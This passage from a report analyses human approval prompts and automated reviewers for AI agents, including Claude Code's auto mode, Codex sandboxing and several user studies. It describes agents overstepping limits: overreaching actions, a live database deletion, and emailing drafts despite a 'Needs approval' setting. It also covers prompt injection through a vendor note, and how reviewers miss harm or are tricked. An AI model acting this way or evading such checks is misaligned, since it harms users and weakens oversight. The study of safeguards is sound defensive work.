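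People may be more willing to grant an agent a standing permission when it is narrow. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that offered standing permissions with limits, such as letting an agent search only one folder. The 16 participants granted a standing permission in 46.3% of decisions when limited ones were available, compared with 13.3% when the only one available covered everything the tool could do. Before the test, 13 of the 16 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully.

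A narrow permission limits what an agent can do after a careless approval. If the agent later tries to exceed that permission, a new prompt appears. The prompt protects the person only if they refuse it, and Yan's rules group refused just a third of the overreaching actions sent back to them for approval.

### Fewer prompts, but no more refusals

The automated reviewer reduced the number of prompts from 18 to 10 and kept all seven that concerned overreach. Participants knew that the assistant would ask only about actions it was unsure of. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 in the group that decided on everything, although the reviewer had probably removed the easiest decisions.

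Even so, they approved 46.1% of the overreach, compared with 40.3%. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it goes in the wrong direction. If habituation, reasoned discounting or overload were driving approvals, fewer and more accurate prompts should have led to better decisions. Perhaps none of them had much influence in such a short session, and many participants considered the actions and found them acceptable.

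The approval rates for individual actions support this.

| Overreach action | Approved every action | Automated reviewer first | Own rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
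| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

(The last column covers only people whose rule was "ask", between 23 and 31 for each action.)

Nobody had asked the assistant to call the airport, but a user might well be glad that it offered, so approving the call is hard to describe as a failure of oversight. With the call excluded, the first group blocked 68% of overreach and the second 60%. Every group refused the public post most often, which suggests that people were paying some attention to what they approved.

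Yan counted an action as overreach if it fell outside the assigned tasks, whether or not the participant wanted it. Participants had also answered questions about similar actions before the simulated day, so their approvals can be compared with their stated wishes. In the rules group, 56 overreach prompts concerned something the participant had earlier said the assistant should never do, and participants approved 24 of them. These 24 approvals are more likely to be real mistakes, though a $12 insurance charge may seem more acceptable than the unspecified "optional add-on" in the earlier question.

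### What an 11-minute session leaves open

Participants finished the study in about 11 minutes on average and spent only around two of those minutes on decisions. That is too little time to show how someone responds after months of nearly identical requests. Yu and colleagues' code reviewers, for instance, became more approving over months.

The paper reports no effect of how far into the session a prompt appeared. Yan used two action orders and adjusted for them, but the scenes always ran from morning to evening, so the published counts allow a rough comparison, which shows no sign that people were tiring. The first group approved 35% of the three overreach actions in the afternoon and 29% of the three in the evening. The group with the automated reviewer approved 42% and 37%. The afternoon and evening actions differed, but some were similar. In the first group, 12 of 34 people approved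 the travel insurance in the afternoon and 11 approved the lounge pass in the evening.

The agent also overreached unusually often, in 7 of the day's 18 actions, and participants had no real money or messages at stake. In ordinary use, they might care more about each decision but see far fewer requests they should refuse.

Assignment was random only for the first 100 submissions. Yan then recruited more people just for the rules group because it was small, and these late recruits made up 19 of its 35 people. When Yan left them out, the rules group did even worse, blocking 25.0 points less overreach than the first group (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2). So the late recruits didn't create the result, but the fully randomized comparison has only 16 people in the rules group.

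### Giving people the facts they need

Some requests look harmless unless the person knows what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". The agent follows hidden instructions in a vendor's note and copies raw invoice rows into "report.csv", then asks to send the file to the auditor. Because the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, someone has to know how the agent made the file to see that the request breaks the user's restriction.

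The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and split them into four groups of 20, each of which saw a different version of the approval prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The conventional version showed a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a full chronological log of the agent's steps.

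The fourth version contained the same facts as the third but connected the relevant ones. In the invoice example, it showed participants that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. They still had to work out that this broke the user's restriction.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Difference (points) | Median decision time |
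|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 36.7 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 46.7 | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 55.0 | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, joined into one consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 61.7 | 33.2 s |

The difference between the two approval rates matters because a prompt could reduce unsafe approvals just by making people refuse everything. This difference grew with each version, so people got better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones.

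Most of the improvement came from adding information. Participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with the short description, 39 with the full log and 29 with the version that connected the facts. The researchers' adjusted estimate is that connecting the facts reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it may have made no difference. Participants did seem to decide about five seconds faster with the connected version than with the log.

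The benefit of the added information is easier to believe, because the drop from 55.0% to 32.5% is nearly three times as large. But Hossain and colleagues give no adjusted interval for it and don't say whether they assigned the versions at random. They also didn't preregister the analysis, which they describe as exploratory.

#### What the extra reading would cost

People made better decisions, but they took about twice as long as with the conventional prompt and refused more harmless requests. Whether the improvement is worth the extra time and refusals depends heavily on how common unsafe requests are.

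Suppose 1 request in 100 is unsafe and people behave as they did in the experiment. Replacing the conventional prompt with the fourth version would then prevent one unsafe approval in about 325 prompts. Users would spend roughly an hour and a half more in total answering those prompts and would refuse about 19 more harmless requests. That may be worthwhile if the unsafe approval would have leaked a company's customer records, but not if it would have created a file in the wrong folder.

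People probably wouldn't keep reading so carefully for that long. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so careful reading often caught one. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare, and they recommend studies that vary how common violations are. Their statistical model included trial order, but they don't report whether participants approved more unsafe requests later in the session.

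The fourth version also depends on software to find the right facts. Participants in the experiment received correct statements, but a working system has to produce its own. In a separate test, the researchers' monitor detected 107 of 120 violations. It was less reliable when recognizing a violation required connecting several steps, which is when a person most needs help. A confident but incorrect statement could mislead someone who would have noticed the problem in the log.

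### Tired of the prompt or unable to judge it

With the conventional prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests in a session of about 20 minutes. The prompt left out the facts that made many of these requests unsafe, which explains the approvals better than fatigue does. In the invoice example, even a fresh, conscientious reviewer would probably approve the file. Twelve decisions are hardly enough to cause fatigue, especially when half the requests are dangerous.

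When a user approves a request they should have refused, the record may not show whether the prompt was uninformative or the user was tired. Showing fewer prompts helps a tired user but doesn't fix an uninformative prompt. That prompt needs a clearer explanation, which a tired user may not read.

Comparing early and late decisions would help distinguish fatigue from other causes. Fatigue is likely if people catch most bad requests at first and miss more as prompts accumulate. If they miss just as many at the start, they may lack information or may not object to the action, as with Yan's airport call.

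The two problems can also reinforce each other. People can learn to stop reading prompts that give them no basis for a decision. Wang and colleagues found that some products, including Manus in its default setting, ask for permission without giving any context.

People sometimes approve dangerous commands even when the information they need is on the screen. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Players made about 409,000 decisions, and roughly a third of the commands were threats. They missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands but 35.0% of those that tried to access things like stored passwords and keys.

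Players most often failed to catch the command "npm run analyze", which they approved 64.7% of the time. It runs a script stored in the project, and the agent's history, just above the prompt, showed that this script would send data to an outside address. Players may not have read the history, or they may have read it without understanding the script.

People can also check an agent's work and still miss the problem. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but they never generated the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found defects much more often on some tasks than on others. They paid attention and did not lack information in general, but they looked in the wrong place and had no signal to look elsewhere.

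A clearer display can increase confidence without improving judgment. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, however, people's confidence matched their accuracy better with the joined-up statement than with the log. The statement may have helped because it concerned the specific request they had to judge.

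### Changing how often an agent asks

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) varied how often people checked an agent, but studied ordinary errors rather than dangerous requests. Their 48 participants supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every type of task twice, once with a single check at the end and once with additional checks along the way.

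The researchers decided where to put the checks using a model that weighs the time a check takes against the expected time to find an error and redo the work that followed it. The agent in the shopping task, for example, had an 87.5% chance of getting each of eight steps right, so it would complete all eight correctly only about 34% of the time. When errors are that common, a check early in the task can save a lot of rework.

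Additional checks cut the average task time from 265 seconds to 229. Each check was 38% shorter because people had fewer steps to review. The extra checks reduced task time by about 29% when the agent made its error early, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Most participants (81%) preferred having the extra checks.

This is good evidence that a few well-placed checks can be worth the interruption, but it is much weaker evidence about approval prompts. The agents made an error in six of each person's seven trials, so people usually had an error to find, and the study measured time and preference rather than how many harmful actions people let through. The model also accounts only for time, so it would rarely pause before a step that almost always succeeds, even if that step could delete something irreplaceable.

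Players' miss rate in the browser game fell after the first few commands, then rose again toward the end. The rise could be fatigue, but players may also have rushed as the clock ran down, according to scalex.dev. The site also describes an internal Anthropic study in which 1,053 testers missed 86.4% of threats when the agent asked about everything. Anthropic cited the study when it made automated review the default. The site's summary doesn't give enough detail to separate the effect of fatigue from that of prompts that were hard to judge.

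*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how asking for approval more often could make an agent less safe. Each request uses some of the reviewer's attention, so by the 300th request a reviewer may approve a malicious action they would have caught among the first five. Under the model's best policy, the agent asks about only some actions. The reviewers are simulated, so how quickly real people tire remains an assumption.

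An example shows why that assumption matters. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful. A selective system asks about 50 actions, including eight of the harmful ones, and an attentive user stops 90% of those eight, or about seven. If the agent asked about all 1,000, the user would have to stop more than 72% of the harmful actions to do better. A user who still catches 80% after hundreds of prompts is therefore safer with the agent that always asks. A user who catches only 50% by then is safer with the selective system, even though it never asks about two of the harmful actions.

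## Sorting an agent's actions by risk

An approval prompt is worth showing when the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of asking. For a single action, the agent should ask when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the user doesn't want the action, and L is the loss if it goes ahead anyway. d is the chance that the user catches an unwanted action when asked, and c is the loss from asking. L and c have to be in the same unit, such as minutes of work.

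Suppose an agent wants to delete a branch from a server that a team shares. There is a 2% chance that the user doesn't want this, and the team would lose 300 minutes of work if the deletion were a mistake. If the user catches 60% of unwanted deletions, each prompt saves 0.02 × 0.6 × 300 = 3.6 minutes on average. Answering takes half a minute, so the agent should ask. If the branch is a local copy that the user can restore in five minutes, a prompt saves less than four seconds and isn't worth showing.

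Besides taking time to answer, prompts lead users to refuse some harmless actions by mistake, and extra prompts may make users less attentive to all the others. Suppose a new type of prompt appears 20 times a day, saves 0.6 minutes each time and takes 0.5 minutes to answer, for a gain of two minutes a day. Suppose also that the user's other prompts guard against expected losses of 60 minutes a day, and the added interruptions lower d for those prompts from 60% to 55%. The user then loses three minutes a day on the other prompts, so adding the new type causes a net loss of one minute a day.

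OpenAI, which makes the Codex agent, uses a similar calculation for automated code review, according to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5-Codex*. A comment on code is worth showing if the expected benefit of a correct comment exceeds the time to check it plus the expected harm from a false alarm. The formula has no equivalent of d, which amounts to assuming that developers act on every correct comment.

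Nobody knows these quantities precisely, and p depends heavily on what the user wrote. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested how often four agent products took actions outside the scope of the request, using 500 ordinary tasks and about 7,500 runs. In one result, highlighted by *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code's rate of overreach per task rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the researchers removed the sentence stating what the agent was authorized to do (p for a single action would be lower). A user might therefore prevent more overreach by stating at the start what the agent is authorized to do than by answering prompts later. But the agent may only have been responding to that kind of sentence, without working out the limits of the task, so the benefit could be smaller outside the benchmark.

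The prompt itself affects d, since people in Hossain and colleagues' experiment refused more unsafe requests when it gave them the relevant facts.

### Reversibility and harm to other people

Being able to undo an action, for example by restoring a backup, reduces L only if someone notices the problem in time. If a team has an 80% chance of spotting a bad deletion and restoring the files in ten minutes, and otherwise loses 300 minutes of work, then L is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 300 = 68 minutes.

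L should also include losses to people other than the user. The user spends time answering a prompt, but a colleague may lose work or a customer's data may leak if the action goes wrong. A user who thinks only about their own time will want too few prompts for actions like these. The other people also can't refuse, because the agent never asks them.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, propose sorting actions by reversibility and impact. Their system first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of low-risk ones, and asks a person about the rest. Hospitals that rank drug alerts by severity do much the same. Both approaches sort mainly by L and leave out p, so they can produce many useless prompts. Sending an email is irreversible, for example, but a user who has just dictated one doesn't need a prompt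 about it.

### When asking about fewer actions protects people better

If an agent asks about every action, users stop a share d(all) of the harmful ones. If it asks about only a few, they can stop a harmful action only when the selection includes it. Let r be the share of harmful actions that the selection passes on to the user. Asking about a few then protects people better only if

r × d(few) > d(all)

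For example, suppose users catch 60% of harmful actions when asked about every action. Asking only about selected actions, which include 83% of the harmful ones, is safer only if users catch more than 72% of the harmful actions they see. Even if they caught all of those, they would miss the other 17%.

Fewer prompts don't automatically make people more attentive. In Yan's experiment, the automated reviewer referred every overreaching action to people, so r was 1, but they blocked no more of these actions than when they had to decide on every action.

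The formula counts all harmful actions equally. If they differ in severity, r should be the share of the total potential loss that comes from the actions the system asks about. A system that asks about nine minor mistakes but lets the agent delete the company's only customer database without asking has an r of 90% by count, but close to zero by loss.

### How Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions

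Claude Code's auto mode takes most of these decisions away from the user. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan. Most new sessions no longer use the older default of asking before each command or edit, which produced the 93% approval rate.

Anthropic describes three tiers. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text, run freely. So do edits inside the project folder, because developers can review and undo them with version control, software that stores earlier versions of the code. An automated reviewer judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

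Users who clicked "always allow" may have approved whole categories of risky commands, such as anything that starts with "python". Auto mode drops the broad rules it recognizes, because they would let the commands most able to cause damage skip the reviewer. It keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter.

The reviewer is a language model that sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the reviewer, and removes the results of earlier actions because a web page or file could contain an attacker's instructions. Removing this information makes some actions harder to judge. For example, if the agent proposes canceling "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

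The review has two stages. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer and errs toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same information again and reasons through the decision before answering.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
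| Actions tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |

The second stage removes most of the wrong blocks but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for similar cases could be from about 9% to 30%.

Those 52 cases come from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. They exclude overreach that nobody noticed, and the reviewer might do better or worse on it. For the same reason, the test can't show whether the reviewer catches more than people do.

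In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), which doesn't clearly authorize overwriting the project's history. Wang and colleagues argue that better models can't fully solve this problem, because the user's message may not contain enough information to determine what they meant.

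A prompt could be especially useful when an action is fairly likely to be unwanted and the user knows whether they want it. But auto mode normally allows or blocks such an action without asking.

### About half of its blocks are correct

Suppose 50 of every 10,000 actions are harmful. The two-stage reviewer blocks 83% of those, or about 42. It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,950 harmless actions, or about 40, so about half of its blocks are correct. The fast filter alone would block about 47 harmful actions and 846 harmless ones, so 5% of its blocks would be correct.

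The 50 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If only 5 actions in 10,000 were harmful, about 9% of the two-stage reviewer's blocks would be correct, which is close to the figure for the heart monitors in San Francisco. But a wrong block does much less harm than a false alarm in a hospital. The block goes back to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task, and the user may never know.

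If users could review each blocked action and choose to allow it, some harmless actions would go through, but so would any harmful ones they approved by mistake. If they refused 80% of the harmful actions they saw, the share of harmful actions stopped would fall from 83% to 66%.

### Why repeated blocks bring back the user

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. This keeps a mistaken block from ending the session, but it also gives an agent pursuing something harmful more than one chance. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be 43% in three attempts and 98% in 20.

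Claude Code therefore stops the agent and consults the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session. If the session is running without a user, it ends. The limit of 20 stops an agent that mixes blocked actions with harmless ones and so never reaches three in a row.

Repeated blocks are also good evidence that something needs attention. If wrong blocks were independent and happened 0.4% of the time, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million times. Such runs are certainly more common than that, because an agent with a legitimate goal may try several similar actions and the reviewer may misjudge all of them. But the user can help in that case too, by making clear that the action is allowed.

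### Independent tests of auto mode

Ji and colleagues built AmPermBench to test auto mode on requests whose target or scope is ambiguous. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that outside testing found a miss rate as high as 81% and that 36.8% of actions fell outside the reviewer's scope. Some of the misses may therefore come from how auto mode sorts actions, since it runs edits inside the project without review even if the user didn't want them.

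The 81% miss rate is consistent with Anthropic's 17%, which comes from ordinary work at the company, because AmPermBench concentrates on the kind of case that is hardest for the reviewer. A user who gives precise instructions should see a miss rate much lower than 81%, but one who often writes "clean this up" may see a rate higher than 17%.

The reviewer also gives the user's own words a lot of weight. *Ajar* (2026) tested which actions auto mode would block by instructing the agent to propose particular ones. The reviewer blocked some of the actions when the instruction was in the system prompt (background instructions separate from the user's messages), but allowed every action tried when the instruction was in the user's message. This makes sense if the user wants the action, but people also paste in text from emails and websites without reading all of it. The reviewer might mistake an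 instruction hidden in that text for the user's own request.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether auto mode could catch harm that doesn't appear in the command. For example, "make clean && make" normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program, but a file in the project determines what it deletes, so it could also delete the source code and its entire history.

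A research system called Caper runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. It saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command there without internet access, and records which files changed and which connections the command attempted. A model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot.

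One benchmark had 682 tasks that covered various kinds of danger. The other had 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each of these had a harmless version that used the same request and command.

| | Tasks harmed, varied dangers | Tasks harmed, hidden damage | Harmless versions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | n/a |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
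| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper by itself | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode did little to prevent the hidden damage, and the nine-point difference between it and no approval could be chance. But the setup differed from the product Anthropic sells, because the reviewer ran on an OpenAI model and a third company's model proposed the commands. The no-approval runs also used a different harness. The fairest comparison is between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code, because both used the same agent and reviewing model. There, seeing a command's effects cut the share of tasks with hidden damage from 62.7% to 6.9%.

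Caper's report also cut the share of harmless versions that Caper's reviewing model blocked from 61.8% to 1.0%. Without the report, the model blocked them because they looked identical to the harmful ones. An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but like a person, it can't assess the risk of "python3 setup.py" without information about what the script does.

The results may be weaker against a determined attacker. A malicious tool could run harmlessly during the trial and do its damage later, and neither benchmark included such a tool. Rolling back the workspace also can't undo anything that has already left it, so the trial must run without real network access. For commands that need a live service, the reviewer still has to judge part of the effect in advance.

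### Sandboxes

A sandbox reduces L by limiting what the agent can reach. If the agent can write only to one folder and has no internet access, a bad command can't email a password or delete files elsewhere on the computer, so there is less reason to ask about each command. Anthropic has reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, but that figure doesn't show how many harmful actions still got through.

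OpenAI's Codex combines a sandbox with an automated reviewer. Actions inside the sandbox run freely, and the reviewer judges requests to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, leaving 720 requests that the user would have seen with manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of these and rejected seven. After four of the rejections the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

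In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved. It missed 9.7% of simulated overreach and 0.7% of simulated attacks that used planted instructions. Both miss rates are lower than Anthropic's 17%, but Anthropic tested on overreach from real sessions, so the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better.

The 99.1% also depends on how carefully those users approved requests. If it applies to the 720 requests in the example, users would have approved six or seven of the seven that the reviewer rejected. Those could be safe requests that the reviewer rejected by mistake or dangerous ones that users would have let through. OpenAI can't tell which by comparing the reviewer's decisions with users' approvals, because it introduced the reviewer partly out of concern that users approve requests without understanding them.

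Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers tricked the reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer also never checks actions inside the sandbox, so an agent could still ruin files it has permission to edit.

The main practical difficulty is deciding where to set the sandbox's boundary. Each new tool may need its own exception, and many ordinary tasks require internet access. Wang and colleagues describe a July 2025 incident in which a Replit agent deleted a company's live database because the sandbox gave it access to live systems during development work.

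If too many routine actions reach the reviewer, OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation advises adjusting the sandbox before making the reviewer more permissive. For example, a user could give the agent access to one extra folder for temporary files. This removes the unnecessary requests while keeping the reviewer just as strict about everything else.

### Approving a plan

An agent can show the user a plan and ask for approval once, so a plan with 20 steps needs one prompt instead of 20. The user can also see how the steps fit together. This works well when the agent has misunderstood the goal, because the user can correct it before it does any work.

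Approving a plan works less well when the agent departs from it. Before their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues watched eight people use agents for tasks such as booking a trip. The most common error was a mismatch between what the agent said it was doing and what it did. One agent's activity list said it had chosen July 4 as the start date, but the screen showed July 9. Someone who had approved the plan would have had no reason to object to that step. Dangers can also be as hard to spot in a plan as in a command, since "run the database migration" sounds fine even if the migration deletes three tables.

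A system called *Hedwig* (2026) adjusts how often it asks for approval of a plan. In its evaluation, a simulated user had approved 95% of past requests, so the system inferred that this user wanted fewer check-ins and let low-risk plans skip approval. Plans that involved security-sensitive files still required approval.

Keeping those exceptions is sensible, because a user with a high approval rate may have stopped reading, and the system would mistake their fatigue for trust. Such a user may lose little at first when the system relaxes its rules, because they weren't checking the plans anyway, but they lose the chance to start paying attention again. The system could avoid this by checking whether the approved plans turned out well before relaxing its rules.

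### "Always allow" and permissions that are hard to withdraw

Choosing "always allow" removes future prompts for an action, including useful ones. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff had let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. Since a Python program can do almost anything, those users had turned off most of the protection without deciding to.

Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent products in early 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval while running, and 14 accepted written policies. Permissions tended to grow during use, and only two products let users narrow them again.

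Michael and Roesner found similar problems when they tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. After a user gave Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, access to a folder, the researchers found no way to revoke that access within the app. A new session started without the permission, but reopening an old one brought it back. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 proposals by researchers, and only 6 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

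Users can't always tell who is making the decision either. Claude's chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but when Michael and Roesner selected it, the chatbot sometimes created a draft email without asking, saying that their message had implied permission. That may have been a reasonable guess, but users who choose "Needs approval" would expect to be asked, and they could only prevent these drafts by blocking the tool entirely. Codex was clearer, with a visible setting for automated review that was off by default.

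Findings like these are hard to reconcile with one of Wang and colleagues' main conclusions, that no deployed system relies on a model alone to decide whether an action is safe. Auto mode does so for most risky actions and involves the user only after repeated blocks. Users know best what they want, as Wang and colleagues say, but companies have increasingly decided that asking them every time is too burdensome.

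A system could also learn to predict what each user would approve. Wang and colleagues cite one that predicted users' decisions with 85.1% accuracy. Accuracy alone doesn't show that such a system is useful, because a program that always predicted "yes" would be right 93% of the time for Claude Code users and would catch no harmful requests.

### When to check during a long task

During a long task, the agent also has to decide when to ask. Zhou and colleagues used a model to find the schedule of checks with the lowest expected total time. The model assumes that when users find something wrong, they look back through the steps for the first error, correct it, and wait while the agent redoes everything after it.

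The shopping task in their experiment shows why the timing of checks matters. Each of its eight steps took the agent about 20 seconds to redo. If the agent gets the first step wrong and the user checks only at the end, redoing the work takes 160 seconds. A check after step four would cut this to 80. But if the agent makes its mistake in the last step, redoing it takes 20 seconds either way, and the earlier check only takes up the user's time.

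Most of the 48 participants preferred the extra checks, which reduced average task time by 13.54% overall. The reduction was 17.4% for shopping and 15.6% for a cooking game, but 7.5% for image editing. These results don't show that the model's timing is better than a simpler rule, such as checking halfway, because participants never tried one.

Participants also cared about things the model leaves out. One wanted more checks for something important, like planning a trip, and fewer for adding groceries to a cart. The model scheduled frequent checks during shopping because the agent made many mistakes there. The participant's preference was based on L in the decision rule, whereas the model's frequent checks were due mainly to p.

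Because the model includes only time, it also assumes that the agent can fix every mistake by redoing the step. If a step sends a confidential file to the wrong person, a check afterwards is too late, so the agent has to ask before it acts.

Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money, emotional burden and risk to the model. They also suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. Those checks would probably slow some tasks, so they would look like a failure in a study that measured only completion time.
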